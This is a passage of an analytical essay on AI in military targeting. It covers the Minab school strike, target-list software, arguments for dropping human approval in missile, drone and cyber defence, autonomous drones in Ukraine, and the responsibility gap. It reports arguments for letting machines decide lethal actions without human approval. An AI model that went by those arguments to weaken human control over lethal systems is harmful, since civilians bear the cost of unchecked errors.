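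Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published the findings. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the compound next door. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejected the mission's report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

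No published evidence shows that an AI system put the school on the target list. The wrong label had been out of date for at least seven years, since before Claude existed. Unnamed officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) said in April that it seemed increasingly certain that Claude had identified the school. But it cites only a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline says that AI "got the blame" and that the truth is far more worrying.

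Some evidence suggests that AI played a less direct part. O'Connor writes that media reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. These reports came after the March denials and are consistent with a person having made the original error. Software could have moved an old entry to the top of the strike list, or staff could have skipped a check because they assumed the system had done it. The Pentagon has released nothing that would confirm or rule out either possibility.

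Staff can also skip checks when no AI is involved. The New York Times (2026) notes that militaries sometimes don't verify target information in the opening days of a war. The Pentagon had also reduced the staff who looked for civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme, launched in 2022, that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

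### The case that approval is only formal

Critics of target lists argue that a person who approves entries under these conditions exercises very little judgment. This argument does not depend on AI having caused the strike on Minab. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

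Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. An officer who stops to investigate one entry delays the rest. If commanders measure success by the number of targets struck, they will notice the delay at once, but a mistaken approval may go undetected for months. Feldstein thinks the time for reviewing the intelligence is already far too short, making mistakes inevitable. Automation bias makes such mistakes more likely.

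More time would help the officer only if there were independent evidence to check. A reviewer who sees a map marker, the words "naval facility" and a high score can confirm that the three agree, but they may all come from the same old record. At Minab, the analyst's note would have changed the decision, but it was in another system. Studying the entry on the screen for an hour would not have revealed the problem, although a glance at recent satellite pictures might have.

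Villar makes a legal version of this argument in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. To tell whether a civilian has lost legal protection, a reviewer has to know what the person is doing and in what circumstances. Software that proposes targets reduces those circumstances to features it has found to be correlated, and produces what Villar calls "weaponized data", a target profile ready for approval. Villar thinks the operator then lacks the context needed to judge the profile. Villar does not have this objection to software that only displays information and leaves the operator to decide which people or objects are lawful targets.

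The line between displaying and recommending is less sharp than Villar suggests, because an officer who receives a recommendation can still watch the drone footage behind it if the software links to it and there is time. Villar's claim that AI does not infer contextual information is too strong now that a language model can read an intelligence report and explain how it bears on a target. But a related worry remains, because an officer who has no time to read the report can't tell whether the model understood it.

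In an April 2026 essay for MIT Technology Review, *Why Having 'Humans in the Loop' in an AI War Is an Illusion*, the neuroscientist Uri Maoz argues that people don't really understand AI's inner workings and so are "effectively flying blind" (Maoz, 2026). On this view, even an overseer with plenty of time and a full file would be approving the result of a process that nobody can follow.

How much an officer needs to know about a model's reasons for proposing a target depends on what the officer can check without them. If the software proposes a tank in an open field, a new picture will show whether the tank is there, and the model's reasons hardly matter. A score of 87 for a man's membership of a militant group is much harder to check. The model may have scored him highly because he often changes phones, as militants do, but so do people who have fled their homes. An officer who knew this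 would give the score less weight. If the officer sees only the number, and it is the main evidence against the man, the officer has nothing to compare it with.

A language model can write out reasons for its proposal, but they aren't a reliable record of how it arrived at that proposal. Küsters and Conradie warn that a model's confident prose can hide a wrong answer. The written reasons are still useful if they name evidence that the officer can look up. For example, an officer who reads "vehicles seen entering at night" can ask for the footage. A vaguer reason, such as that the building "fits a pattern of military use", gives the officer almost nothing to check.

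Commanders have always acted on advice whose origins they couldn't fully trace, but they can question a human analyst, and 20 analysts will usually make different mistakes. If one model scores every entry, the same flaw affects them all. Feldstein writes that design flaws can cause outsized problems when one system turns so much of the intelligence into recommendations.

### What defenders of these systems can reply

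The Israeli military says that a list only starts the process, since analysts must then examine each target independently. The US system also sends targets through the chain of command for approval. If those checks work, a brief review at the first stage does no harm, just as a doctor can skim a list of patients whom a computer has flagged for tests. Even a 10% error rate would be tolerable in a list of leads for further investigation.

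This reply works only if the later checks use other information. Abraham's sources allege that in Gaza, targets on the list were often bombed without serious examination first. At Minab, the school was struck despite several layers of review. One case can't show how often review succeeds, because outsiders don't hear about the schools that reviewers removed from the list.

Defenders can also point out that people made deadly targeting mistakes before these systems existed. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with two US strikes in Afghanistan. The 2015 strike hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, whom the military had misidentified. A fair test of target lists would compare them with the human process they replace, over the same number of strikes.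 Neither the US nor Israel has published the figures needed to do this.

A lower error rate can still lead to more deaths if the number of strikes rises. If a staff strikes 100 targets and 10% are wrong, it makes ten mistakes. With software that halves the error rate and allows 1,000 strikes, it makes 50. Whether that is worse overall depends partly on whether the extra strikes shorten the war. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, and the war in Iran offers some support for this view. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told the White House that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

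Software could also make targeting more accurate. The public figures are old. Air Force Times reports that in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the version in use over Iran. They also measure object recognition in images, while the mistake at Minab was about what a building was used for.

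A program designed to find errors might have caught that mistake. It could compare each target's label with the latest satellite pictures and hold back any site where they conflict, such as one labeled a naval facility where the pictures show a playground. It could also search other agencies' databases for notes like the one from 2019. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that merely copies current practice can speed up such errors.

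Küsters and Conradie accept that greater precision might in theory reduce civilian deaths, but say there is no evidence that it has done so in practice. They put most of the blame on the organisations that use the software, because incentives and political choices determine whether reviewers have the time and authority to reject a target. That seems right for both wars. With the same software, an organisation could give a reviewer 20 seconds or half an hour, and could show them the original intelligence or only a score.

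Software's clearest advantage over a paper file is the records it can keep. A system can log when an officer opened an entry, which pictures and reports they looked at, how long the review took, and how often each officer rejects a target. Logs from Lavender, if they exist, could settle much of the dispute between Abraham's sources and the Israeli military. Logs from Maven could show what the people who approved the strike on the school had in front of them. The logs would be most useful if investigators also recorded the outcome of each strike, because otherwise nobody can tell whether quick approvals were worse than slow ones.

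## The argument that machine speed leaves no room for approval

An officer who has to approve a strike on a building can stop to look at recent satellite pictures. A ship's crew can't do the equivalent when a missile is seconds away. Supporters of more autonomy start from cases like the second, and their argument has four steps:

1. Some attacks unfold faster than a person can judge and approve a response.
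2. In those attacks, a side that waits for approval loses.
3. Opponents will not wait for approval.
4. So armed forces have to stop requiring a person to approve each action.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives a fuller version of the argument, based on a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Software can make observing and orienting almost instant, but as long as a person decides, the cycle can't be shorter than the time that person takes. If a staff takes ten minutes to gather and interpret reports and one minute to decide, software that gathered and interpreted them in a second would cut the total from eleven minutes to about one. Even faster software couldn't cut it below a minute. An opponent who let a machine decide as well might finish in seconds.

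The article limits its conclusion to situations where the difference in speed between attack and defence settles the outcome, and argues that people should keep most other decisions. That limit matters because the first two steps of the argument are about "some attacks", while the argument's conclusion is about every action. The argument can justify dropping approval only where there is too little time for it.

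### A time budget

If a ship detects a missile 9 kilometres away flying towards it at 300 metres per second, the missile will arrive in 30 seconds. If ten arrive together and one operator has to approve each shot separately, the operator has three seconds for each.

Even that is too generous, because the ship's own equipment needs part of the 30 seconds. Suppose the computer takes five seconds to confirm a track, and the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 2 kilometres away. An interceptor that flies at 600 metres per second covers 2 kilometres while the missile covers one, so the crew has to launch it when the missile is still 3 kilometres out, ten seconds before impact. That leaves 15 seconds for a decision about one missile. (The delays and the interceptor's speed are invented.)

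| Case | Time for one decision | Time for each of ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Missile detected at 9 km | 15 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Same missile detected at 45 km | 135 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Planned strike on a fixed building, with four hours to review it | 4 hours | 24 minutes |

The first premise is true of this attack, because nobody can read a display, consider whether the object might be a friendly aircraft and approve a shot in a second and a half. But the time available depends on the defender's equipment and staffing as well as the missile's speed. A radar aircraft that spotted the missile at 45 kilometres would give the crew nine times as long to decide. A second operator would double the time for each missile, and an officer could also approve one response to the whole group.

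A planned strike on a fixed building has no such deadline. In 24 minutes an officer could look at recent pictures and search for notes like the one about the school at Minab. There may be a deadline if the target is a person about to leave the building. Even then, an attacker who waits usually loses an opportunity, whereas a crew that waits to shoot down a missile can be killed.

Commanders also create some of the time pressure. According to the reports about Lavender, officers were under extreme pressure to strike at a high pace. A commander who orders 1,000 strikes in a day and finds no time for careful approval could order fewer strikes or assign more reviewers.

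### Missile defence

Armed forces have dealt with the shortest deadlines by approving categories of target in advance. A crew might set its gun to fire, for the next ten minutes, at anything that approaches from the north at more than 250 metres per second and less than 50 metres above the sea. The height limit helps exclude airliners, which can reach that speed but do not normally fly that low.

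The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons accommodates this argument with an exemption. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* explains that supervised weapons for intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks" don't need the senior review that most autonomous weapons do. The exemption covers weapons that target missiles, drones and other equipment, not people.

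The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine makes a humanitarian case too, arguing that requiring approval of each interception during a mass drone attack could lead to more military and civilian casualties than letting a supervised interceptor like the Octopus fire by itself. This is convincing when a mistaken interception wastes only an interceptor while a missed drone may kill people, but less so when friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed.

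### Jamming in Ukraine

For most attack drones in Ukraine, the main obstacle to human control is losing the radio link, rather than the pilot's reaction time. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it using live video from its camera. Jammers fill the drone's radio frequencies with noise, and a drone that loses contact may go off course before it reaches the target. Engineers have responded by automating the last part of the flight.

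NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flew it with a control stick, selected a moving car and saw a red flash, which meant the drone had locked on. He let go of the stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. Its onboard computer can take over for the last 500 metres, using a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise targets.

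At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, the drone would cover 500 metres in 20 seconds. A pilot with a working link could use that time to look again and break off if a bus stopped beside the target. The automation doesn't remove approval, since the pilot has already chosen the car, but the pilot can't withdraw that approval if jamming has cut the link.

Automated guidance seems to make drone strikes much more likely to succeed. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate at around 10–20% without it and 70–80% with it. On average, each successful strike therefore takes five to ten drones without automated guidance and fewer than one and a half with it. The study drew on interviews with military officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting high success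 rates.

The technology has also spread quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that small FPV drones got it on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026. A defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, or about 110 a day. Most of the Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect targets as well as track them, so some of these strikes may have hit vehicles that no person picked out, but the source's figure doesn't count those separately.

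Observers disagree about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded that nobody had, based on more than a dozen interviews with developers, military insiders and analysts, though one developer said both sides had the capability but didn't use it widely. But CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* judges that Russia has probably fielded one, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians found that intercepted V2Us lacked the communication equipment an operator would need but carried computers powerful enough to run recognition software.

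The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody approves a V2U's target in flight, but it doesn't show how well the drone chooses targets. CSIS notes that Russia has kept using the drone despite civilian casualties. An officer told Euromaidan Press that in Ukrainian battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see.

Militaries can counter jamming without automating their drones. A fibre-optic drone trails a cable that carries the pictures and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot can stay in control until impact. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved far more effective than AI targeting. Russia also uses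 networks in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another, according to The Strategist. Each option has its limits, and a cable would hardly suit a Hornet, which can fly more than 200 kilometres.

Ukraine's shortage of soldiers would give it reason to automate even without jamming or a fast-moving enemy. Its frontline units have 50–60% of their intended number of soldiers, and one brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week. Automated guidance could let one operator attack several targets at once, and CSIS found that new operators could learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day.

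### Cyber defence

An attack on a computer network can spread faster than a person can approve a response. Suppose an intruder's program doubles the number of infected machines every minute. Security software can stop the infection by isolating the first machine at once, but if it must wait ten minutes for an analyst's approval, 1,024 machines will be infected.

The software isolates a machine by cutting its connections, usually leaving one open so analysts can examine it. It can also block traffic from a suspicious address. Both steps are easy to undo, so the software can act on weaker evidence. The earlier formula for when to fire gives the threshold as *k*/(*k* + 1), where *k* is how many times worse a false alarm is than a missed attack. If missing a real intruder is 50 times as bad as wrongly disconnecting an employee's laptop for 20 minutes, *k* is 1/50, and the software should act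 whenever the chance of an intrusion is above about 2%.

That threshold would be far too low for a computer that controls a hospital's equipment. Attackers can also exploit automatic isolation by faking an intrusion so that defenders disconnect their own machines. A sensible policy would let software isolate laptops by itself but require a person's approval to isolate a few critical systems.

The Cipher Brief's article on decision speed cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between a software flaw's disclosure and its first known use in an attack. The average fell to about a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and less than a day in 2026, and the tracker projects that it will reach one minute by 2028. AI tools can now write repairs for the flaws they find, but the article warns that if a person has to review each repair, attackers may use the flaw before it is fixed.

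So far, the figures support faster review more than abolishing it. A person can check an urgent repair within a day, but an organisation that installs repairs once a month is too slow. If the average does fall to a minute, review after disclosure will come too late, and organisations will have to install some repairs automatically or disconnect the vulnerable systems first.

Review is also worth little if the reviewer doesn't understand the work. The article gives the example of Microsoft's "digital escorts", US-based staff who entered code changes on behalf of engineers in China who maintained US government cloud systems. The escorts had less technical skill than the engineers and often didn't understand the changes. Their approval slowed the work without making it much safer.

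AI-assisted attacks became much more common in autumn 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches.

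This strengthens the case for automatic response, mainly because of the volume. Analysts who could examine every alert in the spring may not keep up if the number of alerts has grown at a similar rate. But the British agency also said that the attacks were not novel and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. Much of that practice, such as installing patches promptly and limiting who can log in, happens before an attack, so a person has time to approve it.

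The Pentagon's directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop in 2023 that he believed the 2012 version had excluded them too. He said that several other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement. He didn't mention speed, but Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) reported that the exclusion gave military programmers more freedom to automate cyber operations so that officials could launch them faster.

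The exclusion applies to cyberattacks as well as defences. Isolating a laptop is easy to undo, but the effects of an automated attack on a power grid may not be. The case for automatic defence therefore doesn't justify excluding attacks as well. Because they are excluded, the safeguards on them depend on how strict the other policies are.

### Opponents who won't wait

Russia's continued use of the V2U somewhat supports the premise that opponents won't wait for a person's approval. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some senior US defence leaders think the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

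Often, though, a defender has the same amount of time whether or not its opponent waits for human approval. The missile in the time budget takes 30 seconds to arrive whether an officer or a computer approved its launch. The opponent's waiting matters more when each side keeps reacting to the other, as when a defender blocks an intruder's route into a network and the intruder's software looks for another. A side that takes ten minutes over each move may always be responding to its opponent's previous move.

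Automation can also leave both sides worse off. If a military gains an advantage by automating alone and suffers a serious disadvantage when only its opponent automates, each side has a reason to automate regardless of what the other does. Once both have automated, the advantages cancel out, but both have taken on the risk of machine errors. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains how a government could sincerely want an agreement to keep human approval and still prepare to do without it. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, since a software update could remove the approval step without changing how a drone looks.

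### Errors at machine speed

A machine that doesn't need approval for each action can repeat a mistake many times before anyone stops it. Suppose an update makes a ship's system classify a friendly type of drone as hostile, and the system fires every three seconds. If the supervising officer takes a minute to notice and switch it off, it will have fired 20 times. Thirty ships with the same update could make the same mistake on the same day.

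The danger is greatest when one side's automatic response looks like an attack to the other. *Army of None* opens with the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, when Petrov doubted a warning of a missile attack. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation. A system that automatically launched missiles in response to the warning could have started a nuclear war.

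This is a much stronger objection to automatic retaliation than to automatic interception. A ship's crew that shoots down a decoy has wasted an interceptor, but a crew that fires at the country that supposedly launched the decoy may start a war. Retaliation can usually wait for a person to decide, unless the incoming attack might destroy the means of retaliating.

### The white van and the ridgeline

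Many of these objections lead to the same suggestion, that people should exercise their judgment earlier. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and to define appropriate human judgment for the whole engagement process. Two 2026 essays from the Modern War Institute at West Point disagree about how much of that judgment people can exercise before an attack instead of during it.

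Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in the Modern War Institute essay on system design that a human in the loop does not become more essential as the stakes rise. He imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van in a combat zone. Soldiers who see a white van have to judge from its movements, the timing and its distance from known threats whether it carries explosives or a family. If those cues are systematic enough to guide a person, Santoro says, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he argues, the soldiers are relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for deciding to kill.

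Santoro gives a similar answer to the objection that every battle is different. He argues that a situation too strange for a model with extensive training data is likely to defeat a tired operator as well. He also thinks commanders and political leaders should decide in advance how many missed threats to accept in return for fewer civilian deaths, instead of leaving that to each soldier. Operators would still watch the system for signs of general failure, but they would not second-guess individual decisions.

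In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, draws the opposite lesson from his own mistake during a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks that AI might have helped by combining the sensor data and pointing out contradictions, but that it would be wrong to let it decide whether to fire.

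Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, where little is ambiguous. But a child crouching by a city street might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and social cues to tell which. He believes AI calculates probabilities but cannot judge, and that more data won't change this.

His story is weak evidence that people decide better than machines, since he had elite troops and air support and still got it wrong. A machine with the same misleading reports might have made the same mistake. The claim that AI can never make such judgments is also stronger than his examples support, now that large models can interpret complicated scenes. That claim is more persuasive for current small drones, whose cheap onboard computers run much simpler models.

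Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has only seconds and knows nothing the system doesn't. He is also right that leaders should choose the balance between the two kinds of error beforehand. But he treats high stakes as though they always came with short deadlines, and a planned strike on a building can have very high stakes and still allow hours for a decision. His choice between systematic cues and unreliable intuition also omits a person's ability to understand cues that nobody thought to include in the training data. For example, a soldier might notice wedding ribbons on the van and understand at once what they mean.

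The monitoring he recommends requires many engagements. If a system's rate of wrongful attacks doubled from 1% to 2%, operators would expect two in 100 engagements instead of one. But a system still at 1% would produce two or more about a quarter of the time, so they couldn't tell that the rate had changed. A crew defending against hundreds of drones might gather enough data if it learned which shots were mistakes, but a unit that attacks three vans a month would not.

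How much a person can add also depends on how long the soldiers have to decide about the van. If it is 200 metres from a checkpoint and approaching at 20 metres per second, they have ten seconds and need a rule worked out beforehand. If it is parked outside a market and they are watching it by drone, they can wait to see who gets in.

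## Who is responsible when a person approved the machine's decision

Suppose soldiers watching a parked van call in a strike because software has scored it as a threat, and the strike kills a family. The soldiers approved the strike, but a commander told them to use the software, a company trained it and a government bought it. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns its own way of choosing targets, it may not be fair to hold anyone responsible for its mistakes.

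### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about civilian machines such as lifts and robot pets. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to weapons. Together, their arguments have four premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.
2. The makers of a learning machine may be unable to foresee or control what it does.
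3. The commander who uses it may be unable to do so either.
4. Nobody can fairly blame the machine.
5. So if the machine does wrong, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Matthias draws on Fischer and Ravizza for the first premise, and their account of responsibility also underlies the tracking and tracing conditions. People have control in this sense if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary product's manual gives the user this control by describing what the product will do. If someone burns the house down while using a candle normally, we blame the user, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.

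A manual can't specify how a machine will behave if the machine keeps learning. Matthias imagines office lifts that adapt to traffic and strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the system had changed its own parameters since engineers installed it.

Sparrow's example is an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Its programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong people, and the more it learns from experience, the less they can predict what it will do. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander ordered the launch, but if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, that order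 didn't determine whom it killed.

In Sparrow's view, we can't blame the aircraft either, because blame makes sense only for something we could punish. Destroying a machine would count as punishment only if it could suffer and we would feel we had seriously wronged it if we learned it was innocent.

Sparrow then argues that fighting a war justly requires that someone can answer for the people killed. Without that, he writes, we treat the enemy "like vermin". He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

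### Where learning matters

Only the premises about foresight depend on whether a system follows written rules or learned its behaviour. Nobody can blame a pressure mine either, but the soldiers who laid it knew what it would do, so there is no gap in responsibility.

Matthias holds that the programmer is always responsible for errors in an ordinary program, because engineers can inspect and correct its written rules at any time. With a neural network, engineers can only run tests and infer what it has learned. If the network keeps learning in use, those tests go out of date, and some mistakes are an unavoidable part of how it learns.

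Rule-based programs and learned models do differ, but less sharply than Matthias claims. A program with 200 interacting rules can behave in ways its programmers didn't expect, and good tests of a model with fixed weights can give its users a fairly reliable error rate. Matthias dismisses such figures because, he says, knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that none will go wrong. But we often hold people responsible for risks without expecting them to foresee the particular harm. A driver who keeps running red lights is to blame for the crash that results, even if they couldn't have predicted at which junction it would happen.

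Sparrow's argument requires more than a machine that learns, because the aircraft in his example acts on its own beliefs and goals. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that sometimes go astray. His point about the commander doesn't apply to a model that scores buildings, because the model has no goals of its own. The point applies better to an agent that sets its own sub-goals, although a commander still chose the overall goal.

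### Who could answer for the weapon

A commander can be responsible for releasing a weapon whose behaviour is uncertain. Artillery shells sometimes land off target, and we hold the officer who ordered the fire responsible for that risk. Sparrow objects that this argument treats a weapon that chooses its targets like one that sometimes misses them. He argues that the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.

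That objection is convincing if the commander has to answer for each killing as though they had ordered it directly, but less so if they answer for the decision to launch. Someone who sends a poorly tested weapon into a city has taken a serious risk with other people's lives, whatever the weapon then does. If the weapon was well tested and tightly limited and still killed a civilian, the death might be an accident.

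The philosophers Matthias and Sparrow both accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician who is steering a Mars vehicle from Earth and loses it in a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Sparrow objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. How often that would happen depends a lot on how well armed forces test their weapons and limit their use.

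Sparrow compares future weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions without being fully responsible for them, and whose commanders don't fully control them. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, argues that the idea of a machine that makes real decisions but isn't responsible for them is incoherent. The example of children suggests that the idea is coherent. It also suggests how the law could deal with such machines. Using children under 15 to fight is a war crime, and the commander is guilty of that crime whoever the children kill. A similar rule could make it an offence to use a weapon without adequate testing.

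Responsibility can also be shared. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command offers a solution to Sparrow's problem. For example, a general might answer for adopting the weapon, a commander for where it operates, and an operator for launching it. But if everyone acted reasonably on what the others had told them, each person's share may be too small to blame them for.

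Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, an arrangement they call a "blank check". This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the person has consented. But agreeing to take the blame for a killing is different from having controlled it, and a general who agreed would prevent few mistakes without the power to delay or reject the weapon.

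Finally, states are responsible for what their armed forces do. This responsibility is the hardest to avoid because it doesn't depend on finding a guilty individual. For the same reason, a state can pay compensation without anyone learning who made the mistake.

### Whether approval closes the gap

Matthias rejects the "trivial solution" of having a human expert verify a diagnostic machine's results, because such machines are meant for places without experts. If every machine could have an expert, he writes, nobody would need the machine. This objection is weaker for target lists, since an officer might check in ten minutes a proposal that a team would have needed days to find. Sparrow thought human approval would avoid the problem of responsibility for a while, until competition pushed armed forces to drop the approval step. But he also saw that a pilot who relies on software to tell friend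 from foe acts on a judgment the pilot didn't make.

An officer who approves a strike is responsible for a mistake only if they could have discovered it. An officer who has recent pictures, time to look at them and permission to say no is responsible for approving a strike on a building that is obviously a school. If the pictures are in another system and the officer has 20 seconds to decide, the officer has hardly any control over the decision, even though investigators can name them as the person who approved it.

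Villar notes that the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target falls on those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. A planner who arranges a review that can't catch mistakes may therefore breach that duty.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes decisions that a machine makes and a person approves as the product of "distributed agency", which arises from people and machines working together. Bode warns that a human in the loop may be there only for show, and that focusing on the last step draws attention away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data. Even the machine's contribution reflects human choices, including those of the people who labelled its training examples.

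### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the operator at the last step can take the blame for a system they had limited control over, while the technology keeps its reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

In 1979, a clogged filter set off an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't show the water level directly, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters, but early headlines blamed human error.

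In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that type. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. Elish argues that if the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

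In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off because Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation. She had been looking down before the crash and bore some of the blame, but she was the only person prosecutors charged.

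Elish doesn't claim that this always happens. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish writes mainly about public perceptions of blame, which can differ from legal liability.

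Military inquiries sometimes also excuse the operator, as the US Navy's inquiry did with the captain of the *Vincennes*. An approving officer could therefore become a scapegoat, but it may also be that nobody faces serious consequences.

### Twenty seconds and a score of 93

In a hypothetical case, targeting software gives a bakery a score of 93 out of 100 as a weapons store because vans load there every night. An operator sees the score, a map marker and the words "night-time vehicle loading", and approves the target after 20 seconds. The strike kills nine people. Tests had shown that 10% of targets with scores above 90 were wrong, and the commander had sent 50 such targets for approval that day.

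| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The score and a one-line reason, but not the error rate | Asked for the footage, which takes ten minutes, or refused to approve |
| Commander | The error rate and the pace of the review | Sent fewer targets, allowed more time or required recent pictures |
| Developer | That the training data included few bakeries, and that 93 didn't mean a 93% chance | Tested the model on such buildings, or displayed the error rate beside the score |
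| State | That earlier strikes had gone wrong and that it had cut the staff who look for civilians | Restored the staff or suspended the software |

The operator was closest to the deaths but knew the least. Even knowing the error rate, the operator would have seen only a 10% chance that this particular target was wrong. But the commander could expect about five wrong targets among the 50. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one was 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. The commander could be almost certain that approving the whole list unchecked would lead to strikes on the wrong buildings, without knowing which ones.

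How to divide the blame depends on further details. If other operators often asked for the footage and nobody objected, this operator was careless. If the commander reprimanded anyone who took longer than 20 seconds, the commander bears most of the responsibility. The developer is less to blame if the manual explained the problem and the commander ignored it.

Khyati Singh discusses a similar case in Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), where software mistakes a hospital for a command centre. Singh warns of "accountability by default", in which the final operator is held solely responsible despite lacking the time or information to challenge the machine. In the bakery case, however, several people could have foreseen this kind of mistake and prevented it. They therefore bear some moral responsibility, though it may be that none of them is criminally liable.

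### Why criminal law may reach none of them

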